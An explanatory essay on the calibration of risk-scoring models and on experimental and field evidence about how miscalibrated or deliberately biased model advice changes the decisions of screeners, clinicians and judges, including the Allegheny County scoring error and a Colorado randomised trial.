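# Miscalibrated model advice: its effect on human decisions and how to check calibration before deployment

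## What a scoring model tells a reviewer and how it can be wrong

A scoring model is a computer program trained on records of past cases to give each new case a number, such as the risk that a child will come to harm at home, or the probability that a patient has a disease or that another AI system's answer is correct. In medicine, child welfare and the criminal courts, the number often goes to a reviewer, who reads it along with the rest of the file and then decides. Sometimes the numbers are systematically wrong, which raises the questions of how they affect the reviewer's decisions and whether it would be better to hide them or let the model decide alone.

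A call screener at a child-welfare office might have to decide whether to send an investigator after a neighbour reports a family. Next to the case file is a model's estimate that an investigator would have an 80% chance of finding the child in danger. Sending an investigator costs money and frightens the family, but not sending one could do much more harm. How should the screener interpret the 80%?

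### Calibration and resolution

Nothing that happens to this one family can show the number right or wrong. The child is in danger or is not, and a score of 80% is compatible with both. Weather forecasters have long lived with this puzzle. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, quote the explanation that the UK Met Office used to give the public: a dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain, but over a long run of days with that forecast it should rain on about 80% of them. The screener's number works the same way. Collect every file that the model scored 80%, follow them all up, and investigators should find danger in about four out of five. A model for which this holds at every score is calibrated. In symbols, with Y = 1 where the outcome occurs and S for the score:

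P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s.

A calibrated score therefore lets the screener predict how many files in a pile will turn out badly, but not which ones. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, considers this the whole purpose of probabilities and adds that somebody has to choose which cases go in the pile. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure that presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped women by other traits could have given her a different number, and both numbers could have been calibrated. The 80% beside the file likewise describes families that are similar on the variables the model happens to use.

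Calibration matters to anyone who acts on a score because it makes a fixed cut-off sensible. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and going without one in the rain causes 3. If the probability of rain is p, the average annoyance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so the umbrella is worth taking when p is above 25%. Silva Filho and colleagues give the general rule that the cut-off should be the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. An agency that regards missing a child in danger as four times as bad as a needless visit should send someone once the score reaches 20%. This works only if danger turns up in about 20% of families with that score. If it turns up in only 5%, the agency is sending investigators where, by its own weighting, it should not.

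A calibrated model can still be of little use. If a model gives every file the same score, equal to the share of all calls that turn out badly, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one family from another. It has no resolution, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) defines as the degree to which the outcome rates at different scores differ from the overall rate. Other authors call this sharpness or refinement. A model can also rank every case correctly but give badly miscalibrated scores. The example below shows the scores that three imaginary models give to ten imaginary files, five of which involve a child in danger.

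| Files | Child in danger? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | yes | 50% | 95% | 20% |
| 6 | no | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 7–10 | no | 50% | 70% | 20% |

Model A is calibrated but has no resolution. Model B ranks perfectly, since it scores every child in danger above every safe child, but it is miscalibrated because all five files it scores at 70% are safe. Model C ranks files 5 and 6 in the wrong order but is calibrated, because four of the five files it scores at 80% turn out badly, as does one of the five it scores at 20%.

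*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives the formula by which the two qualities add up. Count the outcome as 1 or 0 and take the squared gap between score and outcome, averaged over the cases. Then

mean squared error = Var(Y) − Var(E[Y | S]) + E[(S − E[Y | S])²].

Var(Y) is the spread of the outcomes, which no model can change. The second term, resolution, lowers the error, and the third, miscalibration, raises it. For the ten files Var(Y) is 0.25. Both other terms are zero for model A, so its error is 0.25. For model B, resolution subtracts the full 0.25 but miscalibration adds 0.246, so its error is 0.246. Model C's error is 0.16. A and B have almost the same error, but they differ greatly in practice. Anyone who finds out which outcome each of B's two scores corresponds to can relabel them 100% and 0% and have a perfect model, whereas no relabelling will help A.

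### Four kinds of systematic error

People often use "biased" for several kinds of scoring error that affect a reviewer differently. The simplest is a shift, where scores are all too high or all too low. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had compared on 2 million UK patients. The models ranked patients about equally well. The chance that a patient who developed the disease had a higher score than one who did not was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a treatment cut-off of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Shifts often arise because a hospital uses a model where the disease is rarer than where developers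 built it.

Scores can also be too extreme, meaning too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk, even when they are right on average. Van Calster and colleagues trace this to overfitting, in which a model too flexible for its data learns the noise in them. Scores can also be too close to the base rate. Machine-learning researchers call the two patterns overconfidence and underconfidence. A model's scores can be both wrong on average and too extreme. One model of coronary artery disease, built on patients at 18 European and American centres, gave risks that were both too high and too extreme when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients, against 31% in the original data), which by itself would suggest scores that were too low, so it is risky to guess the direction of an error from what one knows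 about a site.

Overall figures can hide errors about particular groups. Suppose half the families with a score of 30% live in the city and half in the country, and danger is found in 20% of the city families and 40% of the country ones. The scores are calibrated overall, but they are too high for the city families and too low for the country ones. For this reason, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* checks calibration separately by race, gender, hospital and type of insurer for a model used across a large healthcare system.

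Finally, a model's answers may be wrong in a class of cases that a person could learn to recognise. For example, a model might answer "danger" or "no danger" for each of 100 files and attach "80% sure" to every answer. It is always right on the 80 files with complete school records and always wrong on the 20 without them. Its 80% is exactly calibrated, so an ordinary calibration check can miss the problem. A reviewer who spotted the pattern could follow the model where the records exist, reverse its answer where they do not, and never err. Real patterns are less tidy, but of the four errors, this one lets an attentive reviewer contribute the most.

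### Risk, confidence and levels

An "80%" on a screen can mean either the risk, which is the probability that the child is in danger, or the model's confidence, which is the probability that its answer is correct. A file with a 20% risk gets the answer "no danger" with 80% confidence. A screener who mistakes that confidence for the risk will send an investigator to one of the safer families on the list.

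Calibrated confidence is also the weaker property. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), a model with calibrated probabilities for every possible answer must have calibrated confidence in its top answer, but the reverse is not true. For example, a model might give 100 files a risk of 80%, and 70 of them turn out badly, then give another 100 files a risk of 20%, and 10 of them turn out badly. It answers "danger" for the first group and is right 70 times, and "no danger" for the second and is right 90 times. It is right on 160 of the 200 files, which matches its 80% confidence, even though every risk score is ten percentage points too high.

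Some advice comes without a probability. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied the Public Safety Assessment, an instrument for judges at bail hearings, in Dane County, Wisconsin. It rates an arrestee's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime on separate six-level scales, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. Nobody can check whether a level of 4 is calibrated until someone specifies the frequency it should stand for, and a judge who sees only the level has to supply that frequency from experience.

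### Four arrangements

An agency with a scoring model can leave it switched off and have the reviewer decide alone. It can use the model for advice, where the reviewer sees the output and makes the decision. It can use the model as a replacement, where the output is the decision and no reviewer is involved. Or it can use separate judgement, where the reviewer and the model each produce an answer without access to the other's, and a fixed rule combines the two. The rule may be an average or confidence routing, which uses the model's answer when the model's confidence is high and the reviewer's when it is low.

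*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a calculation to show why the two judgements should be kept separate. In its example, one patient in a thousand has a disease, and the doctor and the model each catch 70% of sick patients and wrongly flag 1% of healthy ones. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. Two flags raise it to 83.1%, provided that the doctor and the model draw on different evidence and err independently. If the doctor saw the model's flag before raising her own, the second flag adds less evidence, and someone reading the chart later cannot tell how much less.

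Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate both from trust, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and a person may rely on a system without trusting it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) defines over-reliance more narrowly, as an error that only a person who was right to begin with can make. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases by whether the first decision was right, whether the advice was right, and whether the person then changed the decision. To apply these narrower definitions, researchers need the person's answer from before the advice arrived, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a design with successive steps. An office that shows the score as soon as the file opens has no such first answer, so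 it cannot count the errors in this way.

The definitions also rely on hindsight. A screener who follows advice with a calibrated confidence of 80% will be wrong one time in five, and each wrong decision counts as over-reliance, even though following the advice may have been the best choice given what the screener knew. *AI, Take the Wheel* puts the optimal rate of both errors at zero, which is right as an ideal but harsh as a standard for judging a real screener.

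Most of these schemes are meant to achieve complementarity, which means that the reviewer and model together are more accurate than either alone. This is harder than improving the reviewer's accuracy. If a screener is right 65% of the time alone and 75% with advice from a model that is right 85% of the time, the advice has helped a great deal, but the agency would make fewer mistakes by using the model alone.

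### Three meanings of "degrades"

The claim that a miscalibrated model degrades its reviewer's decisions can mean that they are worse than with calibrated advice, worse than with no advice, or worse than if the reviewer were replaced. A single experiment can support some of these claims but not others.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people which of three American cities a photograph showed, first alone and then with a model's answer and confidence. Compared with their first answers, people's accuracy rose by 11.9 points when the model's confidence was calibrated, 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. Miscalibrated advice therefore still helped, but by about five points less than calibrated advice. People without help were right on 65.1% of these photographs on average, and the model alone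 on 70%. Adding the gains to people's average puts those with miscalibrated advice at about 72%, slightly ahead of the model, but this estimate is rough because the groups may have started from different levels.

In the Wisconsin bail trial, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not change the judge's error rate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. The trial had no arm with better-calibrated scores, so it cannot show whether better calibration would have changed the result.

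The relevant comparison depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to recalibrate a model needs the comparison with calibrated advice, while an agency deciding whether to turn the display on needs the comparison with no advice.

Miscalibration can change the model's own decisions, but doesn't always, which complicates the comparison with replacement. In the photograph experiment, the model was right 70% of the time in every group and only its stated confidence changed, so replacement would have performed the same throughout. With a risk score and a fixed cut-off, miscalibration can change who is selected. At a 20% cut-off, NICE Framingham alone would select 206 men in every 1,000, while the calibrated model would select 110. Whether a doctor who saw the NICE Framingham scores would have left out any of the extra 96 depends on whether people correct such scores or follow them.

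## The view that biased advice makes reviewers worse

The view that biased advice makes reviewers worse holds that people accept wrong advice often enough to make mistakes they would have avoided alone. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) describes it as errors that a machine induces when people fail to recognise that its suggestion is wrong. The view does not require doctors to follow every score. If they did, a clinic that displayed NICE Framingham would treat all of the extra 96 men, just as it would if no doctor reviewed the scores.

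Office records rarely prove that biased advice has made a reviewer worse. Files that the model gets wrong are often hard for the reviewer too, so when both make the same mistake, nobody can tell whether she copied it or made it herself. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers choose which files the model gets wrong.

### Wrong confidence, same answers

The photograph experiment by Li and colleagues had 126 participants in three groups of 42. Each person practised on ten photographs of New York, Chicago or San Francisco, filled in a questionnaire and then judged 30 more, without learning which answers were right. The model's true accuracy was 70%, and its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

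The accuracy gains measure how much the advice improved on each person's first answers, not whether the person beat the model. Li and colleagues also report how often people switched to the model's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. The table below converts those rates into counts per 30 photographs, of which the model got 21 right and 9 wrong. The last column adds each gain to 65.1%, people's average accuracy without help. The rows marked "warned" come from a second experiment with another 126 people, who learned at the start whether their model was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated.

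| Model's confidence | Switches to a right answer | Switches to a wrong answer | Gain in accuracy (points) | Estimated final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 5.7 | 2.5 | 11.9 | 77% |
| Overconfident | 5.6 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 72% |
| Underconfident | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 72% |
| Calibrated, people told | 5.7 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 78% |
| Overconfident, people warned | 4.1 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 73% |
| Underconfident, people warned | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 72% |

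(A switch from one wrong city to another costs nothing, so the gains are larger than the difference between the two counts.)

Overconfidence did about as much harm as underconfidence, but in a different way. People using the overconfident model switched to a wrong answer about one extra time in every 30 photographs. Those using the underconfident model passed up about two right answers that people using the calibrated model accepted.

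Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident model and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one noticed that its confidence was off, and both groups trusted their model about as much as the calibrated group did. The problem was hard to notice because, without feedback, people could only compare the model's answers with their own. Even with feedback, ten practice photographs would hardly distinguish a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time.

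Besides the warning, people in the second experiment got feedback after every practice photograph and learned the model's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated model now recognised the problem, but their accuracy hardly improved. People who knew that their model was overconfident switched to wrong answers less often, as intended, but they also switched to right ones less often. Their average trust in the model's predictions was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 among people without the warning, although the predictions were just as good. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a model as they would a coworker, and take overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

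The wording of the warning may be partly to blame. Its example of overconfidence was a model that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the true gap was only 10. Anyone who took 20 points off a stated 80% would have arrived at 60%, which is lower than people's accuracy without the model, and would have had good reason to ignore it. But a badly chosen example cannot explain the response to the underconfidence warning. That warning described a model that states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which should have made people rely on the model much more. When they disagreed with the model, they adopted its answer 45% of the time, against 40% without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

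These experiments support only the mildest version of the view, because participants still did better with miscalibrated advice than with no advice, with or without the warning. Li and colleagues varied only the model's average confidence. They did not test a model whose confidence is too extreme, or one that goes wrong on a particular kind of photograph. They also kept the model's accuracy constant, so they could not show what happens when its answers get worse.

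### Wrong answers for a recognisable group

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how model predictions, including deliberately biased ones, affected diagnoses by 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without model predictions, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 points, and predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points.

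The bias affected one identifiable group. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. This could be a serious mistake in a real ward, where many patients are old and the doctor has other reasons to suspect pneumonia.

The study also tested a popular remedy, which is to show clinicians what a prediction is based on. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In the study, half the clinicians saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. When a model was responding to age, the heatmap highlighted features such as bone density instead of the lungs, which should have looked odd to anyone diagnosing pneumonia.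 But clinicians with heatmaps still lost 9.1 points to the biased predictions. The estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat, but even the top of that range is well short of the 11.3 points lost without them. With the standard model, clinicians gained 4.4 points with heatmaps and 2.9 without.

Every clinician did the two unaided cases first, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. This is a weakness in the design, because tiredness could have lowered accuracy on the later cases. But the cases with standard predictions also came later, and accuracy was higher on those than on the unaided ones, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between standard and biased advice.

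The trial's abstract gives the clinicians' accuracy but not the biased models', so it does not directly show whether the hospital would have done better to let the biased model decide. With biased advice and no heatmaps, clinicians were right about 61.7% of the time. Suppose that each final judgement was either the clinician's own or the model's, and that clinicians adopted the model's wrong answers no more readily than its right ones. Then the model alone must have been right less than 61.7% of the time, and letting it decide would have been even worse. For example, a model that was right half the time would produce this loss of accuracy if clinicians adopted its answer in about half the cases. The second assumption could be wrong, though, since pneumonia is a believable diagnosis in an 80-year-old, and clinicians may have found the wrong answers especially convincing.

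Vicente and colleagues point to other clinical studies with similar results. In one, a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, wrong recommendations made specialists less accurate at choosing antidepressants than they were with no help.

### Errors that outlast the advice

Turning off a biased model does not necessarily undo its effects. Vicente and colleagues asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow, and the students had only to judge which colour was more common. Half did this alone, while the other half saw a label reading "positive" or "negative" above each image, supposedly from an AI system. The label was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

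Students without labels got 1% of those ten images wrong, while students with labels got 35% wrong. The researchers then removed the labels and gave everyone 25 new images. Students who had never seen a label still got 1% of the 40/60 images wrong, but those who had seen them got 26% wrong, so roughly three quarters of the gap between the groups remained.

The new images included five with as many dark cells as light ones, which have no right answer. The model had wrongly given the 40/60 images one diagnosis, and students who had seen its labels chose that same diagnosis for the evenly split images 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the other students. This suggests that the students who saw the labels had learned something from them about where to draw the line between diagnoses, and were applying it to images the model had never labelled. The good advice also had a lasting effect, since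 students who had seen labels made slightly fewer errors on the remaining images, but the task was so easy that there was little room to improve.

Students who made more errors on the 40/60 images rated the system as more helpful, with a rank correlation of 0.74 in the first part. A hospital that asks its staff whether a tool is useful could therefore get the highest ratings from the people the tool has misled most.

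An agency might switch its model off for a week to measure how well its screeners judge without it. If the screeners have picked up the model's errors, they will do worse that week than if they had never used it, and the model will look more valuable than it is. It is unknown how long such an effect lasts. The second part of the experiment followed directly after the first, and the participants were students of about 20 with no experience of the task. Vicente and Matute had found the same effect in members of the general public in 2023, but experienced radiologists may have firmer habits.

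### The reviewer's own confidence

People decide whether to follow a model based on their confidence in their own answer as well as the model's stated confidence. For example, a screener might feel 75% sure of a judgement when she is right about such judgements only 60% of the time. If a calibrated model disagrees with 70% confidence, she will keep her own answer, though the model's is more likely to be right. Another screener, who feels 60% sure but is right 80% of the time, will switch to the model's answer, though her own is more likely to be right. Both mistakes come from the screener's miscalibrated confidence, since the model's confidence is accurate.

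Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied this in three experiments in *Are You Really Sure?*. In the first, people predicted others' incomes, rated their own confidence, saw a model's recommendation and then decided again. They made errors more often when their confidence did not match whether their answer was right. The second experiment left the model out and compared ways of correcting people's confidence. Asking people to think about the opposite answer and giving them feedback on their calibration both worked, but people found the first method more demanding and liked it less. The third experiment brought the model back. People with corrected confidence performed better and rejected good advice less often, but they accepted bad advice just as often as before.

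So better self-knowledge seems to help with under-reliance but not with over-reliance. One possible reason is that advice changes a person's confidence just when she needs to rely on that confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

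In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with prepared wrong answers. This time people declined 44% of the questions without the model and 3% with it. In a later experiment, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without the model and 76 with it, but correctness fell from 28% to 10%.

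Financial incentives helped a little. In the third and fourth of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for declining. In the fourth, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, paid participants consulted the model less (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), and correctness rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined more often, but still only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for paid participants without the model. If the correctness figures are shares of all six questions, the average paid participant lost about 3 cents without the model and about 36 cents with it.

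In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results. People with no money at stake left 1% of questions unanswered, compared with 35% without advice. Automatic display removes the choice that reviewers have when they must open the model's answer to see it, but the effect on how often people declined to answer was about the same.

In child-welfare screening or medical diagnosis, a reviewer's false confidence may matter as much as the loss of accuracy. A screener who is unsure can ask a supervisor or call the school, but she may not do so if a confident but wrong score convinces her that she has the answer.

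### Advised reviewers and the model alone

The experiments give conflicting results on whether faulty advice is worse than no advice, but their results on replacement are more consistent. The table below shows the three arrangements. The accuracy figures from Vicente and colleagues combine all 60 images in the first part of their experiment, and those from Marcoccia and colleagues are for participants with no money at stake.

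| Experiment | Person alone | Person with faulty advice | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, miscalibrated confidence | 65% | about 72% | 70% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions | 73% | 62% | not in the abstract |
| Vicente and colleagues, labels present | 99% | 94% | 83% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, third experiment | 28% | 10% | close to 0% |

In every experiment with complete figures, people given faulty advice did better than the model would have done alone, though only slightly in the photograph experiment. The medical students rejected about two thirds of the wrong labels, so they were a useful check on the model, although its advice made their own judgments worse.

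Vicente and colleagues chose a task that students could do almost perfectly, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions to make their model fail. Both studies placed the model's errors where people knew better, so replacing their own answers with the model's was bound to look bad. A hospital would have no reason to buy a model for a task that its students get 99% right. The model in the photograph experiment was about five points more accurate than people, so it looks more like a product that somebody would install, and its faulty advice helped. Whether advice helps a reviewer seems to depend more on the model's accuracy relative to hers than on its calibration.

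### Is it reasonable to follow bad advice?

Critics of this research can object that the participants acted sensibly on false information. Doctors don't have time to check every tool, and when a hospital introduces a program as a pneumonia predictor, they may reasonably assume that somebody has tested it. In their trial, Jabbour and colleagues used a model trained to predict age but presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan. On this view, the experiment measured the effects of a misleading label and is weak evidence of how people use honest advice.

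The objection affects who is to blame more than it affects the patient. A hospital can mislead its doctors in the same way without meaning to. Jenna Wiens, one of the trial's senior researchers, gives the example of training data from doctors who underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on such data could learn that women are at lower risk, and the hospital would sincerely present it as a heart-failure predictor. Its doctors would be no better able to resist the misleading advice than the doctors in the trial.

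The objection does matter when choosing a remedy. Accurate information should stop people from following bad advice if they do so because somebody has misinformed them, but it will help less if they do so out of habit or to save effort.

The second photograph experiment, in which people were told the truth about their model's calibration, partly supports the objection. Without a warning, people with the overconfident model switched to its answer on 41% of the photographs it got wrong. With the warning, this fell to 32%, close to the 28% for a calibrated model, so most of the extra over-reliance came from believing a false number. But people did not regain the accuracy they had lost to miscalibration, because they then rejected good advice as well, and deception cannot explain that part of the loss.

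The objection is stronger against the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, but argue that this can't explain their results because the advice was usually wrong. Whether following it was rational, though, depends on whether participants had reason to think it was wrong. When the researchers checked some newer models, including GPT-5.5, these often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so a participant used to good answers from such systems had grounds for trusting this one. Participants won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. People with access to the model put their confidence at about 75%, and given that belief, declining to answer would have been a mistake. The near disappearance of "I don't know" may therefore show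 only that people overestimated the model.

The advice was equally bad whether or not money was at stake, but people who stood to lose money consulted it less and were right more often. In the fourth experiment, the gap in correctness between people with and without the model was 17 points without stakes and 11 points with them. So at least some of the original deference was carelessness that people could avoid when they had a reason to.

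The objection applies least to the medical students' errors. Vicente and colleagues described the system as a recent development to help doctors detect the disease early, but told the students nothing about its accuracy. A student who is right 99% of the time should abandon her own answer only for a source that is right even more often, and nothing suggested that this one was. She received no feedback during the task and may not have known how good she was, but she had already had to get at least five out of six practice images right, and she could see the evidence for herself in two colours. Some students may have concluded that the system was using a better rule than the one in their instructions. That would be an understandable mistake for a beginner, and it would also explain why the errors continued after the labels had gone.

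A working call screener has more to go on than a student looking at coloured squares, who has little besides the label and her own eyes. When a software fault gave screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, miscalculated risk scores, they also had case files, callers to question and some experience of which families to worry about.

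## The view that reviewers correct a faulty score

Those screeners are the best evidence for the opposite view, that a reviewer will keep much of a faulty score's error out of the decision. A fault in the model's inputs does not change the caller's story or the rest of the file. A reviewer who sees a low score beside an alarming file therefore has reason to disregard the score, whereas a fixed cut-off treats every family with that score the same way.

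### The Allegheny County error

In August 2016 the county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts, for each child named in a call, whether the authorities will remove the child from home and whether somebody will report the child again. The tool converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score for any child on the call. A removal score of 18 or more also brings up a "mandatory" label, but the screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

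After the launch, the county discovered that the tool's database queries had sometimes returned zeros in place of the real values in a family's record. The model had therefore scored some families without part of their history, and screeners had seen the wrong scores. The county made the error public, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to study how professionals respond to false scores about real children, which no researcher could ethically arrange. They reran the model on the corrected records and compared each new score with the one the screener had seen. They excluded calls that had no score, calls that the county must investigate by law and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls.

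Screeners took the tool into account when choosing which families to investigate. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the families whose recalculated scores would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They investigated about 45% of all families in both periods.

But their decisions followed the recalculated score, which they had never seen, more closely than the score they saw on the screen. The table compares their choices with a simple replacement, in which the county investigates every family with the label and nobody else.

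| On the screen | Families | Investigated by screeners | Investigated under replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | all | 66% | 100% |
| Mandatory label | label was wrong | 57% | 100% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | score was too low | almost 60% | 0% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | all others | about 30% | 0% |

Moving the cut-off down to 11 would raise the last two rows to 100%, but no cut-off between the bands could separate them, because the screen looked the same for both. Screeners did tell them apart, and they also seem to have chosen well by a test that does not depend on the model. After each visit, a social worker decided whether the family needed services. Among the families with displayed scores of 11 to 15 that screeners chose to investigate, more than half of those whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the rest. So for every 100 underestimated families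 in that range, the county visited almost 60 and found about 30 that needed help, all of which the replacement rule would have missed.

Screeners were worse at catching inflated scores than scores that were too low. They investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones, except at the top of the scale. Even there, they investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled families. The evidence that reviewers stop errors is therefore much stronger for missed children than for needless investigations.

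### How much the Allegheny case proves

A recalculated score is what the same imperfect model would have produced from better inputs, so a screener who disagreed with it may have been right. Most of the errors were also mild, with the displayed score equal or very close to the recalculated one. Many of the wrongly labelled families probably belonged just below the threshold, where it matters less whether the county investigates.

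Among families whose recalculated scores qualified for the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. But if the displayed score made no difference for these families, it is hard to explain why the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced.

One possible explanation is that the records changed after the decision. For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that the county may list a different adult as the perpetrator as a case develops. If investigations tend to add information that raises a family's score, some families will look underestimated because they were investigated, and screeners will seem more skilled than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the database fault did. There may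 also have been too few very wrong scores to reveal a modest effect.

The study is retrospective, so it has no comparison group of families whose faulty scores were hidden from the screeners. It is good evidence that, while the tool was broken, using it to advise screeners worked better than replacing them with it would have. It cannot show whether the screeners would have done even better without the tool.

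### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested a similar tool with a proper control group. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. A computer randomly assigned households to two groups, and the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for only one group. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

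The score mostly used the family's past contact with child services to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It did not use the current allegation. A child from a family with a long record could score 20 even if the new call described nothing that legally counts as abuse, and a first report of sexual abuse could get a low score. The workers knew this, and their training included examples of both kinds.

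To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer later admissions involving an injury, or about 0.03 fewer per child against an average of 0.17 (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not the way of combining them, and none of the six was significant at the 5% level separately. The evidence of a benefit is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

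The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about 30% of families in both groups, and seeing the scores did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children, but it did change which families they chose. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Teams with scores also wrote more about siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new information in the call.

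The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where that rule and the control-group teams agreed, the outcome was already known. Where they disagreed, the researchers assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom only the teams chose to investigate would have been no worse off without the investigation. They then tried a range of values for how much an investigation would help the children whom only the rule would have picked. Even with the favourable assumption, teams advised by the algorithm did slightly better than the rule at realistic values, though the difference was within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills say in their abstract that the combination would outperform automation, but for child harm it is safer to conclude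 that it would do at least as well. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the control-group teams did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them.

A county might instead keep its teams but require them to investigate every child with a score of 20. Without the tool, children with that score whom the teams did not investigate later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1, so the teams were already finding most of the children such a rule is meant to catch.

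The Colorado trial tested whether teams could make up for something the model leaves out, and apparently they could. Nobody gave them wrong scores, so it did not test whether people can spot a fault.

### Judges who override

Evidence from bail hearings is less favorable to reviewers. In the Wisconsin trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the recommendations left the judge's error rate unchanged. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. Among the first 1,891 cases, the judge released 705 of 943 people on a signature without the printout and 705 of 948 with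 it.

The printout did have some influence on individual cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge could not see it and 75.5% when the judge could. In most of the remaining disagreements, the judge considered the recommendation too harsh. The judge rejected 162 of the 335 recommendations for cash bail in the group with printouts.

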